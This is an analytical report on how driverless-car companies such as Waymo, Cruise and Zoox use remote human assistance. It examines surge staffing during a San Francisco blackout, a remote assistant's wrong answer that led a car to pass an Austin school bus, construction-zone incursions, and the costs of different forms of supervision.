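Koopman's distinction between software and management is less clear than it sounds. The software did what Waymo had designed it to do, but Waymo had chosen a design in which a late answer could leave a car standing in an intersection. Aurora designed its trucks to pull over if nobody answers. Smith argues for a minimum standard for where an automated vehicle may stop, and thinks that a vehicle that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only Level 3. But on a gridlocked city street, a car may have nowhere better to go.

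### Fewer questions, better order

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. If this cut requests by 90%, from 300 a minute to 30, the backlog in the first example would never form. Waymo could not realistically add enough staff to achieve the same effect.

Waymo gives up a human check on some crossings. The value of that check depends on how often assistants told a car not to go, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always said yes, the check took a great deal of time and added little safety. But if they stopped a dangerous move in only one crossing in 500, they would have stopped 14 across the 7,000 crossings. The remedy is also specific to blackouts, and a flood or a crowd would present different problems.

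SFCTA reported that Waymo was also creating a kind of triage system to put urgent problems first. Suppose 400 cars are waiting, 40 of them are at the head of a blocked lane, and staff can answer 35 requests a minute. If staff take requests in order of arrival, those 40 cars wait almost 6 minutes on average. If staff take them first, all 40 get an answer in just over a minute, and some of the cars behind them can then move without help.

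Triage doesn't add capacity, so low-priority cars wait longer, possibly with passengers inside. It also requires a person or software to identify which cars are blocking others. A car may be unable to detect that the vehicle three places behind it is an ambulance. Waymo has not described how its system sets priorities.

### Fewer cars or more people

When its remote assistants get too busy, Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available. It says it can also bring in more assistants or transfer sessions to another center. Because workload is the trigger, the company can respond without knowing why requests have increased. Waymo's new internal alert, however, responds to a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, so it would probably not detect a surge caused by flooding.

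Cutting the fleet costs the company fares and leaves people without rides, perhaps when they need them most. One resident told Fortune about ordering an Uber to the airport during the blackout because the local train station was not operating. Cutting the fleet also takes time, because cars already on the road still have to get off it. A company therefore has to act while its staff can still cope, and it will sometimes cancel rides to prepare for a surge in requests that never comes. Zoox has not said at what level of workload it acts, and its policy describes only what it intends to do.

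The DMV can now also order a company to run fewer cars in a particular area or at particular hours, according to the California State Assembly paper. Before 2026, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. The new power could make a company prepare better after a failure, but a regulator is unlikely to use it fast enough to stop a failure in progress.

Reserve staff would avoid the loss of service but would be expensive. If all 829 cars in the affected area had asked for confirmation at once, and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed about 415 available assistants to clear the requests within a minute. To clear them within five minutes, it would have needed 83, still more than its entire staff on duty in February. On most days these assistants would have had nothing to do, unless Waymo gave them other work and could call them back within minutes.

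Jain told the hearing that Waymo had "dynamic systems" to add assistants when demand rises. Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Nobody outside Waymo can judge whether the reserve is adequate without knowing that number and how quickly those people can get to their desks.

### The 30-second emergency line

Since July 1, 2026, California has required driverless car companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. The 30-second limit also applies to the two-way voice link that responders use when standing next to a car. The requirement comes from AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, before the blackout.

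Meeting the limit should not take many people. The 31 calls on December 20 lasted 156 minutes in total, over about five hours. Even if none of that was waiting time, answering them would have taken only about half of one person's time. Three or four people with no other duties could have answered nearly all of them promptly, though a larger disaster would bring more calls. Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in remote assistance requests, which suggests that the same staff handled both. A separate hotline team would avoid that problem, but its members couldn't help with the queue of waiting cars.

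The rule guarantees that someone will answer the call, but not that they can move the car, as two of the cases on December 20 show. A dispatcher calling about the car on Grant Avenue was on hold for at least eight minutes while it blocked a fire crew, so a prompt answer would probably have helped. City staff first called about the car on the ambulance's route at 5:28 pm, and by 5:55 they were asking when a field team would arrive. That car apparently needed someone to move it in person, so a faster answer would have made much less difference. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief at the fire department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters reach the company.

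AB 1777 also lets emergency officials message companies to keep their cars out of an area, which could prevent some blockages before anyone has to call. On December 20 the city sent such messages about the Grant Avenue fire at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, but a Waymo car still got in the way. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to feed these messages directly into its software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

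### Work that fell to firefighters and dispatchers

When a driverless car blocks firefighters, they first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive the car away. All of this takes firefighters away from the emergency.

Carroll told the hearing that city responders had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. Smith similarly complains that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. Waymo's representatives agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

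It is unclear how many cars first responders moved on December 20. Waymo knew of two, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. Both numbers are small compared with the 62 retrievals by Waymo's own crews and tow trucks. But a few minutes of a firefighter's time can matter more during a blackout, and the fire department received 58 percent more calls than usual that day.

A company's staffing ratio doesn't count the work of dispatchers and firefighters, so a company that cut its own staff could look more efficient while they did more of the work. The city asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Supervisors also raised the idea of Waymo paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. That would shift some of the work back to Waymo, but the workers would still have to get through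 the same traffic.

### Surges since the blackout

There is no sign that another blackout of this size has tested Waymo's changes. Two other events in San Francisco strained different parts of its response.

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left a fireworks show. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Many people nearby lost cell phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants would be too few for 100 stuck cars even if they were all connected. Waymo says its cars can pull over if they lose contact with staff, but that is hard to do in a solid line of traffic. Neither extra assistants nor the emergency line, which had been compulsory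 for three days, would have solved the connection problem. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Mayor Lurie later contacted the state about Waymo's part in the jam.

Waymo had more warning of a storm on November 18, 2026. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to an entry in a registry of incidents, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The early reduction is some evidence that Waymo now cuts its fleet sooner, as Koopman had urged, but a company gets no forecast of a substation fire.

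## Checking whether the human's answer is right

A remote assistant can answer within seconds and still be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about it. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students. This error is unusually well documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, published both the question and the reply.

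### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence. At about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

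Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, now stopped, sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo car, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

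The answer was therefore wrong, and the car moved after receiving it. The reason the assistant gave that answer is unknown. The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw on the screen, how long they looked, or whether the car would have stayed put without a reply. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstated the evidence because the agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

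Little more has come out since. The NTSB added another illegal school bus passing, on March 25, to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 over other school bus passings. That recall does not explain a person's wrong answer, because the fault was in the software's reasoning, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

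### Distance and delay

Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited the Austin case in its March report. The office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information.

The first explanation is unlikely. Markey's concern about licenses was mainly with Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need a local license. This assistant worked in Michigan and very probably had a US license, so requiring everybody to have one would not have prevented the mistake.

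There is no evidence for the second explanation either. The companies' figures for one-way delay are in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | Not published |
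| Zoox | Not published | 333 |

The bus had its signals on when the Waymo car stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car passed. Any picture taken in between should have shown the signals, even if it reached the assistant in Michigan several seconds late. A frozen or unclear picture could have misled the assistant, but that would be a different fault from ordinary delay. School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo has since been running tests with the Austin school district to better understand stop-arm lighting patterns. The lights may therefore be harder to read on camera than from the street.

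Delay matters more when the scene is changing. Suppose an assistant in the Philippines has to tell a car whether it can pull out while a cyclist approaches at 12 mph. The picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the assistant and the answer takes another quarter to come back, and in that time the cyclist covers about 9 feet. If the assistant spends five seconds deciding, the cyclist covers another 88 feet. Most of the delay comes from the person's thinking time, so moving the assistant closer would barely help. The car has to check for itself that the way is still clear.

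Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

### What a car can check

Markey's office also asked why the car had followed unsafe advice, since every company had assured the senator that its vehicles would not do so. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Nuro wrote that its system is designed to override risky inputs, and Aurora wrote that its trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation.

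Motional, for example, says its vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in the path that a remote assistant has suggested. This kind of check can work well because the vehicle has its own evidence. Its sensors can locate a trash can that the assistant may have overlooked.

The Austin question was different because the car was asking for a fact it was unsure of. It had no better source to check the answer against. Probability theory shows how much a reply should change the car's mind. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at p, and the assistant is right a fraction r of the time, whatever the true answer. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

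p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

| Car's estimate before asking | After a "No", if assistants are right 99.9 percent of the time | After a "No", if they are right 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.9 percent | 32 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent | 84 percent |

If the car rated "Yes" and "No" equally likely and its designers trust the assistants, it should accept a "No". It could reasonably reject that answer only if it had been nearly certain of "Yes" beforehand, and then it would have had little reason to ask. The check is therefore least likely to catch a wrong answer on the questions where the car most needs a person's help.

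Designers could have the car stay put unless the remaining risk is very small. In the second row, it would then wait or ask a second assistant. That would take more human time, and two people looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake. Designers can also choose questions for which a wrong answer does little harm. For example, when a Waymo car detects a collision, it sends an alert for a person to confirm, but it is designed to pull over with or without the confirmation.

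Waymo told Markey that its system is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it validates this in every software release. The Austin case does not disprove that claim, because the answer there was not a path suggestion, but it undermines the broader reassurance that the car makes the decisions and the assistant only offers information. None of the companies gave Markey a figure for how often its vehicles reject advice.

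In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues that such an assistant is in effect driving. He imagines a streetcar whose operator first has pedals, then works remotely with two buttons marked "stop" and "go", and later sees a prompt only when the software can't tell whether a light is red or green. The company then renames the operator a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else. Pressing "go" still makes the streetcar move, because that was the purpose of the prompt. Koopman concludes that anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behavior in a way that affects safety should owe other road users a duty of care, as a driver does.

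The argument is persuasive for questions like the one in Austin. It is less persuasive for a suggested route, which the car can compare with what it senses, or for a question about whether the cabin is clean. Even after a wrong "go", a robotaxi keeps checking for people and vehicles in its way, unlike an ordinary car whose driver misreads a light.

AI agents have the same problem. An agent can refuse a command it recognizes as destructive. But if it asks an engineer whether a database is only a test copy and the engineer wrongly says yes, the agent may have no reason to think that deleting the data is destructive.

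### Other wrong answers on record

In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco after a wrong command from a remote operator, according to a Forbes article that Koopman quotes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) appears to be a third-party copy of Waymo's federal report on the event. The car stopped at the light, then started forward while the light was still red. It detected a moped crossing and braked to a halt. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. No injuries were reported.

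The car accepted the wrong answer about the light. Its collision avoidance still worked and prevented contact, but the rider fell.

The crash report records that the automated driving system was engaged, lists no driver or operator, and doesn't mention the remote operator. Waymo filed it only because a passenger said the moped might have been damaged. Anyone counting wrong remote answers from federal crash reports would have missed this one.

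An earlier mistake caused only delay and confusion. In 2021 a Waymo van carrying a passenger in Chandler, Arizona, came upon traffic cones in a long work zone and sent a request for help. Waymo later said that its remote team "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to resume its route (Autoblog, 2021). Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van that was confused by safety cones* reports that the van moved off as a roadside crew arrived, stopped among more cones, and tried to leave again before a driver could get in.

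Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them:

| Date and place | What the remote operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
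| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. The errors were in steering and braking, so they provide little evidence of how often people answer questions wrongly. Electrek also notes that every remote intervention to appear in a crash report ended in a collision. But crash reports leave out successful interventions, and nobody can calculate how risky interventions are without knowing how many succeeded.

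Markey had asked each company to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional said there had been none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, although May also pointed to its federal crash reports. Aurora replied that its staff only give advice, which doesn't answer the question. Zoox wrote that its crash reports would show whether its tacticians had been involved, but such reports can leave this out, as Waymo's 2024 report shows. These few cases therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate.

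### Why a competent person gets an easy question wrong

Any licensed driver can recognize a school bus with flashing lights. But people searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears, even if they are just as able to see it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study such judgments, offers one explanation. Suppose each scene gives the assistant an impression of how much it looks like a bus with active signals. The impressions vary, so those from active buses and those from everything else form two overlapping bell curves, with averages d standard deviations apart. The assistant says "yes" to any impression above a cutoff. If active buses make up a share p of the scenes, the cutoff that gives the fewest errors overall, measured from the average of the scenes without an active bus, is

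d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

As active buses get rarer, the best cutoff rises, because an ambiguous impression is more likely to be a false alarm. The table shows the result when d is 3.

| Share of scenes with an active bus | Active buses the assistant misses | False alarms among other scenes | Errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7 percent | 7 percent | 67 |
| 10 percent | 22 percent | 1.3 percent | 34 |
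| 1 percent | 51 percent | 0.1 percent | 6 |

In the last row, the assistant is right more than 99 percent of the time but misses half the buses. Their eyesight hasn't changed, yet their accuracy, the usual measure, has improved. Real people may not shift their cutoff this far, and Waymo has not published how often the correct answer to the Austin question is "yes". But a company that scores its assistants by accuracy would reward this behavior.

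Scoring the two errors differently fixes this. If a missed bus counts 99 times as much as a needless wait, the best cutoff in the last row drops back to where it was in the first row. The assistant then misses only 7 percent of active buses but causes about 66 needless waits per 1,000 answers.

Time pressure probably adds to the errors. Waymo grades its assistants on both speed and correctness, so taking a second look improves their correctness score but lowers their speed score. If assistants gave 40,000 answers a week, and five more seconds on each cut the error rate from 0.2 percent to 0.05 percent, the extra time would total about 56 hours a week, the work of one or two more people, and would prevent 60 wrong answers. These error rates are invented, but Waymo could measure the real ones by comparing its assistants' fast and slow answers.

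The wording of the question can also mislead. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and a "No" might mean the vehicle isn't a school bus, its signals are off, or the assistant can't see any signals. Only the first two are reasons to drive on. The NTSB has not said whether the assistant could have answered "can't tell". Asking about the vehicle and its lights separately would make a misunderstanding less likely.

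A prompt also directs attention to what the software flags as important. An assistant answering one narrow question may not look at the children on the sidewalk, although they would be a good clue. Similarly, when a vehicle proposes a path for approval, the person may check whether the path is possible without considering whether the vehicle should move at all.

The other traffic may also have misled the assistant. Four cars had driven past the bus before the assistant replied. If the assistant saw this, they may have inferred, as a driver arriving late might, that the bus was not showing its signals. The order of events fits this explanation, but nothing published so far confirms it.

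### Forty wrong answers a week

If Waymo's assistants gave one answer for every 100 miles its cars drove, they would have given 40,000 answers a week in February 2026. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, 40 of those answers would be wrong. With five times as many cars and the same error rate, 200 answers a week would be wrong. To keep the number at 40, the company would have to cut the error rate to 0.02 percent or have its cars ask a fifth as often.

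Most wrong answers would do no harm, because many requests are about things like the state of the cabin. If one answer in 20 could affect safety, and those answers were wrong as often as the rest, the smaller fleet would receive two dangerous answers a week, or about 100 a year. If better software removed the easier half of the questions, and the error rate on the remaining half was twice the previous overall rate, the fleet would still receive 40 wrong answers a week.

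Waymo's first safeguard is to certify assistants for each type of request. The software blocks assistants from tools they are not certified to use, and all assistants recertify every six months. Team leads hold monthly coaching sessions and review a sample of past requests. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must complete remedial training before returning to live work.

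Sampling works poorly for rare errors. Waymo has not said how large its sample is, but if reviewers checked 1 percent of the 40,000 answers, they would look at 400 a week and find a wrong one less than once every two weeks on average. With about 300 assistants on the payroll, each assistant gives roughly 133 answers a week and makes a mistake about every seven and a half weeks. A 1 percent sample would catch one of that person's mistakes about every 14 years.

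Reviewers would do better to focus on answers that could cause harm, such as those that let a stationary car move. Software could help by comparing an answer with what the car records a few seconds later. In Austin, the car drove past the extended stop arms, so its cameras probably got a better view of them after the assistant had answered. A company could also put recorded scenes with known answers into the queue. Assistants would then see active school buses more often, which should make them less likely to miss a real one. The company would also learn how often assistants miss them. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training.

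Instant decertification keeps someone who has just made a mistake from repeating it the same day. But it works only on mistakes the company finds, and it may discourage assistants from admitting the others. It also treats the error as the assistant's fault, when the cause might be a confusing prompt that will mislead the next person too. Aurora says it investigates why an error occurred and may change the software tool or the procedure. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training. Tesla audits randomly chosen cases and takes an operator off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. None of the companies has published an error rate, so we can't tell which approach works best.

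### What the crash record can tell

Waymo's safety record is good despite these errors. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In February, Waymo had told Markey that its cars were involved in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, over 127 million miles. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, so the lower one does not mean that the cars got worse.

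Both figures include any injury crashes to which a wrong answer contributed, because the cars had remote assistance throughout. At the invented rates of one answer per 100 miles and one error per 1,000 answers, 270 million miles would include 2,700 wrong answers. Whatever the true number, wrong answers have not caused enough injuries to cancel out the cars' advantage over human drivers, so an overall crash rate is a useful check on how much the errors matter.

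The crash rate can't show whether the remote assistants are getting better or worse. If the software improved quickly, crashes could fall even as the assistants gave more wrong answers. The crash rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that end harmlessly, such as the one in Austin, where a child stepping into the road would have depended on the car to stop in time.

In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision (Education Week, 2026). By then, Austin's schools had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses more than 20 times. Even if each passing had a 10 percent chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 12 percent chance of 20 passings without one.

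## Finding failures for which the vehicle never asked for help

A remote assistant can prevent a mistake only if the car detects that it needs help and requests it in time. The Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on January 12, 2026, did request help, but the assistant's answer was wrong. In most of the other known cases, nobody has said publicly whether the car requested help. Much of the evidence came from cameras that Waymo did not own.

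### School buses in Austin

The Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film vehicles that pass a bus while its stop arm is out. Software picks out likely violations, the camera company's staff discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide whether to mail the owner a citation, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes.

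Nobody installed this system to supervise driverless cars. The district searched its footage for Waymo cars only after one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports an assistant police chief's statement that the district's bus drivers had not reported any passings. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the cameras had recorded 12 passings by the time officials noticed the problem in October. The count reached 24 by mid-January.

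The federal regulator, NHTSA, also learned of the problem from outside Waymo. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, lists one incident, taken from a media report, and none reported by the manufacturer. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo did find some cases itself. Its field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on September 22 and then drove on, according to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced it to a software release that had reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and drive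 it on to clear the road.

A car that makes this mistake has no obvious reason to request help, because its software has already decided what to do. Waymo did not mention remote assistance in the recall report, so some of the cars may still have asked for it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked when each driverless car had requested assistance, how Waymo had first learned of each incident, and how often its cars had encountered stopped school buses. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. Of the 24 passings up to mid-January, only the one on January 12 is known to have involved a request.

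Waymo installed its fix on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. The district counted five more violations after Waymo told it on November 5 that the update was in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, but that can't explain the violations after November 17. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, and then recorded two or three more violations.

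The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students, until the fix worked, but Waymo refused. Koopman pointed out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the bus locations in online tracking apps to avoid the buses.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete. People were looking harder for violations by then, which could explain part of the national increase, but this explanation is weaker in Austin, where the cameras had been running since 2024.

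Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the...* (2026). Waymo's claim is informative because the cameras caught about five passings a month between mid-August and mid-January. At that rate, they would have caught about 20 in the roughly four and a half months of school between April and early November, so a count of zero would be very unlikely to be luck. If the district's footage confirms Waymo's claim, either the cars have improved or Waymo has kept them away from the buses.

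The cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers, so Waymo's cars account for well under 1 percent of them. That doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers, because the cars may also make up well under 1 percent of the traffic that meets a stopped bus.

### Freeway construction zones

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make its cars more aware of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began to return to freeways on June 25.

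Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Some cars failed to recognize the construction zone, so they had no uncertainty to report. Others put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. These cars may have detected the cones and still rated driving between them as safer.

Waymo did not say in the report whether any of the 13 cars requested help. One passenger, Elliot Slade, wrote on X that "a remote operator or something came on board" and told the passengers to keep their seatbelts on, according to Guessing Headlights. Just afterward, the car tried to merge, failed, and drove through the cones. The voice could have been a remote assistant, a customer service worker or a recording, and even a remote assistant might have been calling about something else.

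Slade said that "no one was picking up" as the car sped through the construction zone, and that a company representative called after it had stopped in a residential neighborhood (The Washington Times, 2026). Slade also told ABC7 Los Angeles that a highway patrol car had followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Several people could see that the car was in the wrong place, but by Slade's account the passengers could not reach anyone who could stop it.

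Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds inside them, and "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that enters one. The extra assistance helps only if someone or something notices that the car is there. Scott Moura, of the University of California, Berkeley, told the station that transportation agencies already feed data on roadworks into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Software could compare each car's position with the closures in that data and alert staff even when the car has detected nothing wrong. The software would miss any closure that the agency had not entered or had entered in the wrong place.

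Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, doubts that a company can track every hazard this way. Waymo took steps in April to keep its cars out of closures, but the Bay Area cases followed a month later. Koopman counts this as Waymo's third failed quick fix, after those for school buses and flooded roads. He notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, but says the timing doesn't prove that the publicity caused them.

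The problem returned in the fall. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to the description of a video in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo stressed that the US 101 cases involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. In their statements to the press, neither Waymo nor the DMV mentioned a request for help in any of these cases.

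On each of three days, several cars drove into closures: five in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same cones. Staff could have prevented up to 12 of the 16 incursions if they had learned of each day's first one in time to keep the other cars away. Waymo has not published the times, so some incursions may have happened too close together for staff to prevent them.

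Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to California's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Until then, it plans to test on the freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which means paying someone to watch the whole time.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

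In the Cruise case, the car alerted its remote staff to a collision but misclassified it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the car's data. Their report came out in January 2024.

After another driver knocked the pedestrian into its path, the Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software registered the collision but classified it as a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after that kind of collision, so the car moved off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 8 mph. A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because it detected a problem with a wheel, which it treated as a mechanical fault.

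The car alerted Cruise's remote assistance center and sent video, but it did not wait for anyone's permission to move. The short clips that staff received that night ended before the dragging. Hours later, Cruise employees used a longer recording to work out what had happened.

A blocking request after every collision would have let a remote assistant refuse the maneuver. But the assistant would have needed to see around and beneath the car, and might have approved the maneuver after seeing only a clip of the impact. In a recall the next month, Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after such a collision. Staying put is also the safer default when neither the car nor the assistant can locate the pedestrian.

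Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision without waiting for a person's confirmation, so they depend on the software to determine correctly whether the car is free to move.

### A person who watches all the time

A person who watches a car continuously can notice a failure without the car asking for help. Uber had people do this in its test cars, and one of those cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The NTSB published its findings on the crash in November 2019.

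The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 350 feet away, pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it started predicting her path from scratch. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so it sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

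The operator behind the wheel was looking down at a cell phone until about a second before the crash and braked only after it. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

That finding supports continuous watching, but the NTSB also criticized Uber for failing to guard against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people per car to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. After the crash, it put a second person back in its test cars.

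As driving software improves, failures become rarer, which makes it harder for the person watching for them to stay alert. Waymo reported one disengagement per 19,234 test miles in 2025. At 15 mph, a test driver working 40 hours a week behind the wheel would average about 32 weeks between disengagements. Few people could stay ready for that long without some check on their attention.

A person watching the vehicle still catches problems much of the time. Companies' disengagement reports to California include many cases in which a test driver noticed a problem and took over. The Tempe crash shows how badly watching can fail when nobody supervises the watcher, but one crash can't show how often that happens.

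### What each kind of supervision catches

Companies can also record trips and have people review some of them later. The table compares the three approaches, using the estimate that Waymo had 1,190 to 1,590 cars driving at once in February 2026. All the staff numbers are full-time jobs, with 4.2 jobs for each post staffed around the clock.

| | Help on request | Continuous watching | Later review |
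|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Problems the car recognizes | Visible errors, if the watcher is paying attention | Recorded errors, including those nobody noticed at the time |
| How soon | Seconds after the request | About a second from inside the car, longer from a distance | Hours to weeks |
| Full-time staff for Waymo's February fleet | About 300 | 830 to 1,110 with six cars per remote watcher; 5,000 to 6,700 with a person in every car | 6 to 8 to review 1 percent of driving time |

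Six cars per remote watcher is the middle of the range in which people did best in the simulated monitoring experiment. The review estimate assumes people watch recordings at eight times normal speed, but reviewers who have to study the details would need more time.

A remote watcher with six screens would have had a fair chance of noticing a car that stopped for a school bus and then set off again. The watcher would probably have been too late to help the pedestrian in the Cruise accident, because the car moved off within seconds and the watcher might have been looking at another screen.

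Later review costs the least by far, but it can only prevent the next failure. It would have suited the school bus problem, in which the same fault recurred for weeks. It also works only if the recording includes the error and reviewers recognize it. Cruise's staff watched video on the night of the collision, but the recording ended too soon to show the error.

### How many trips to review

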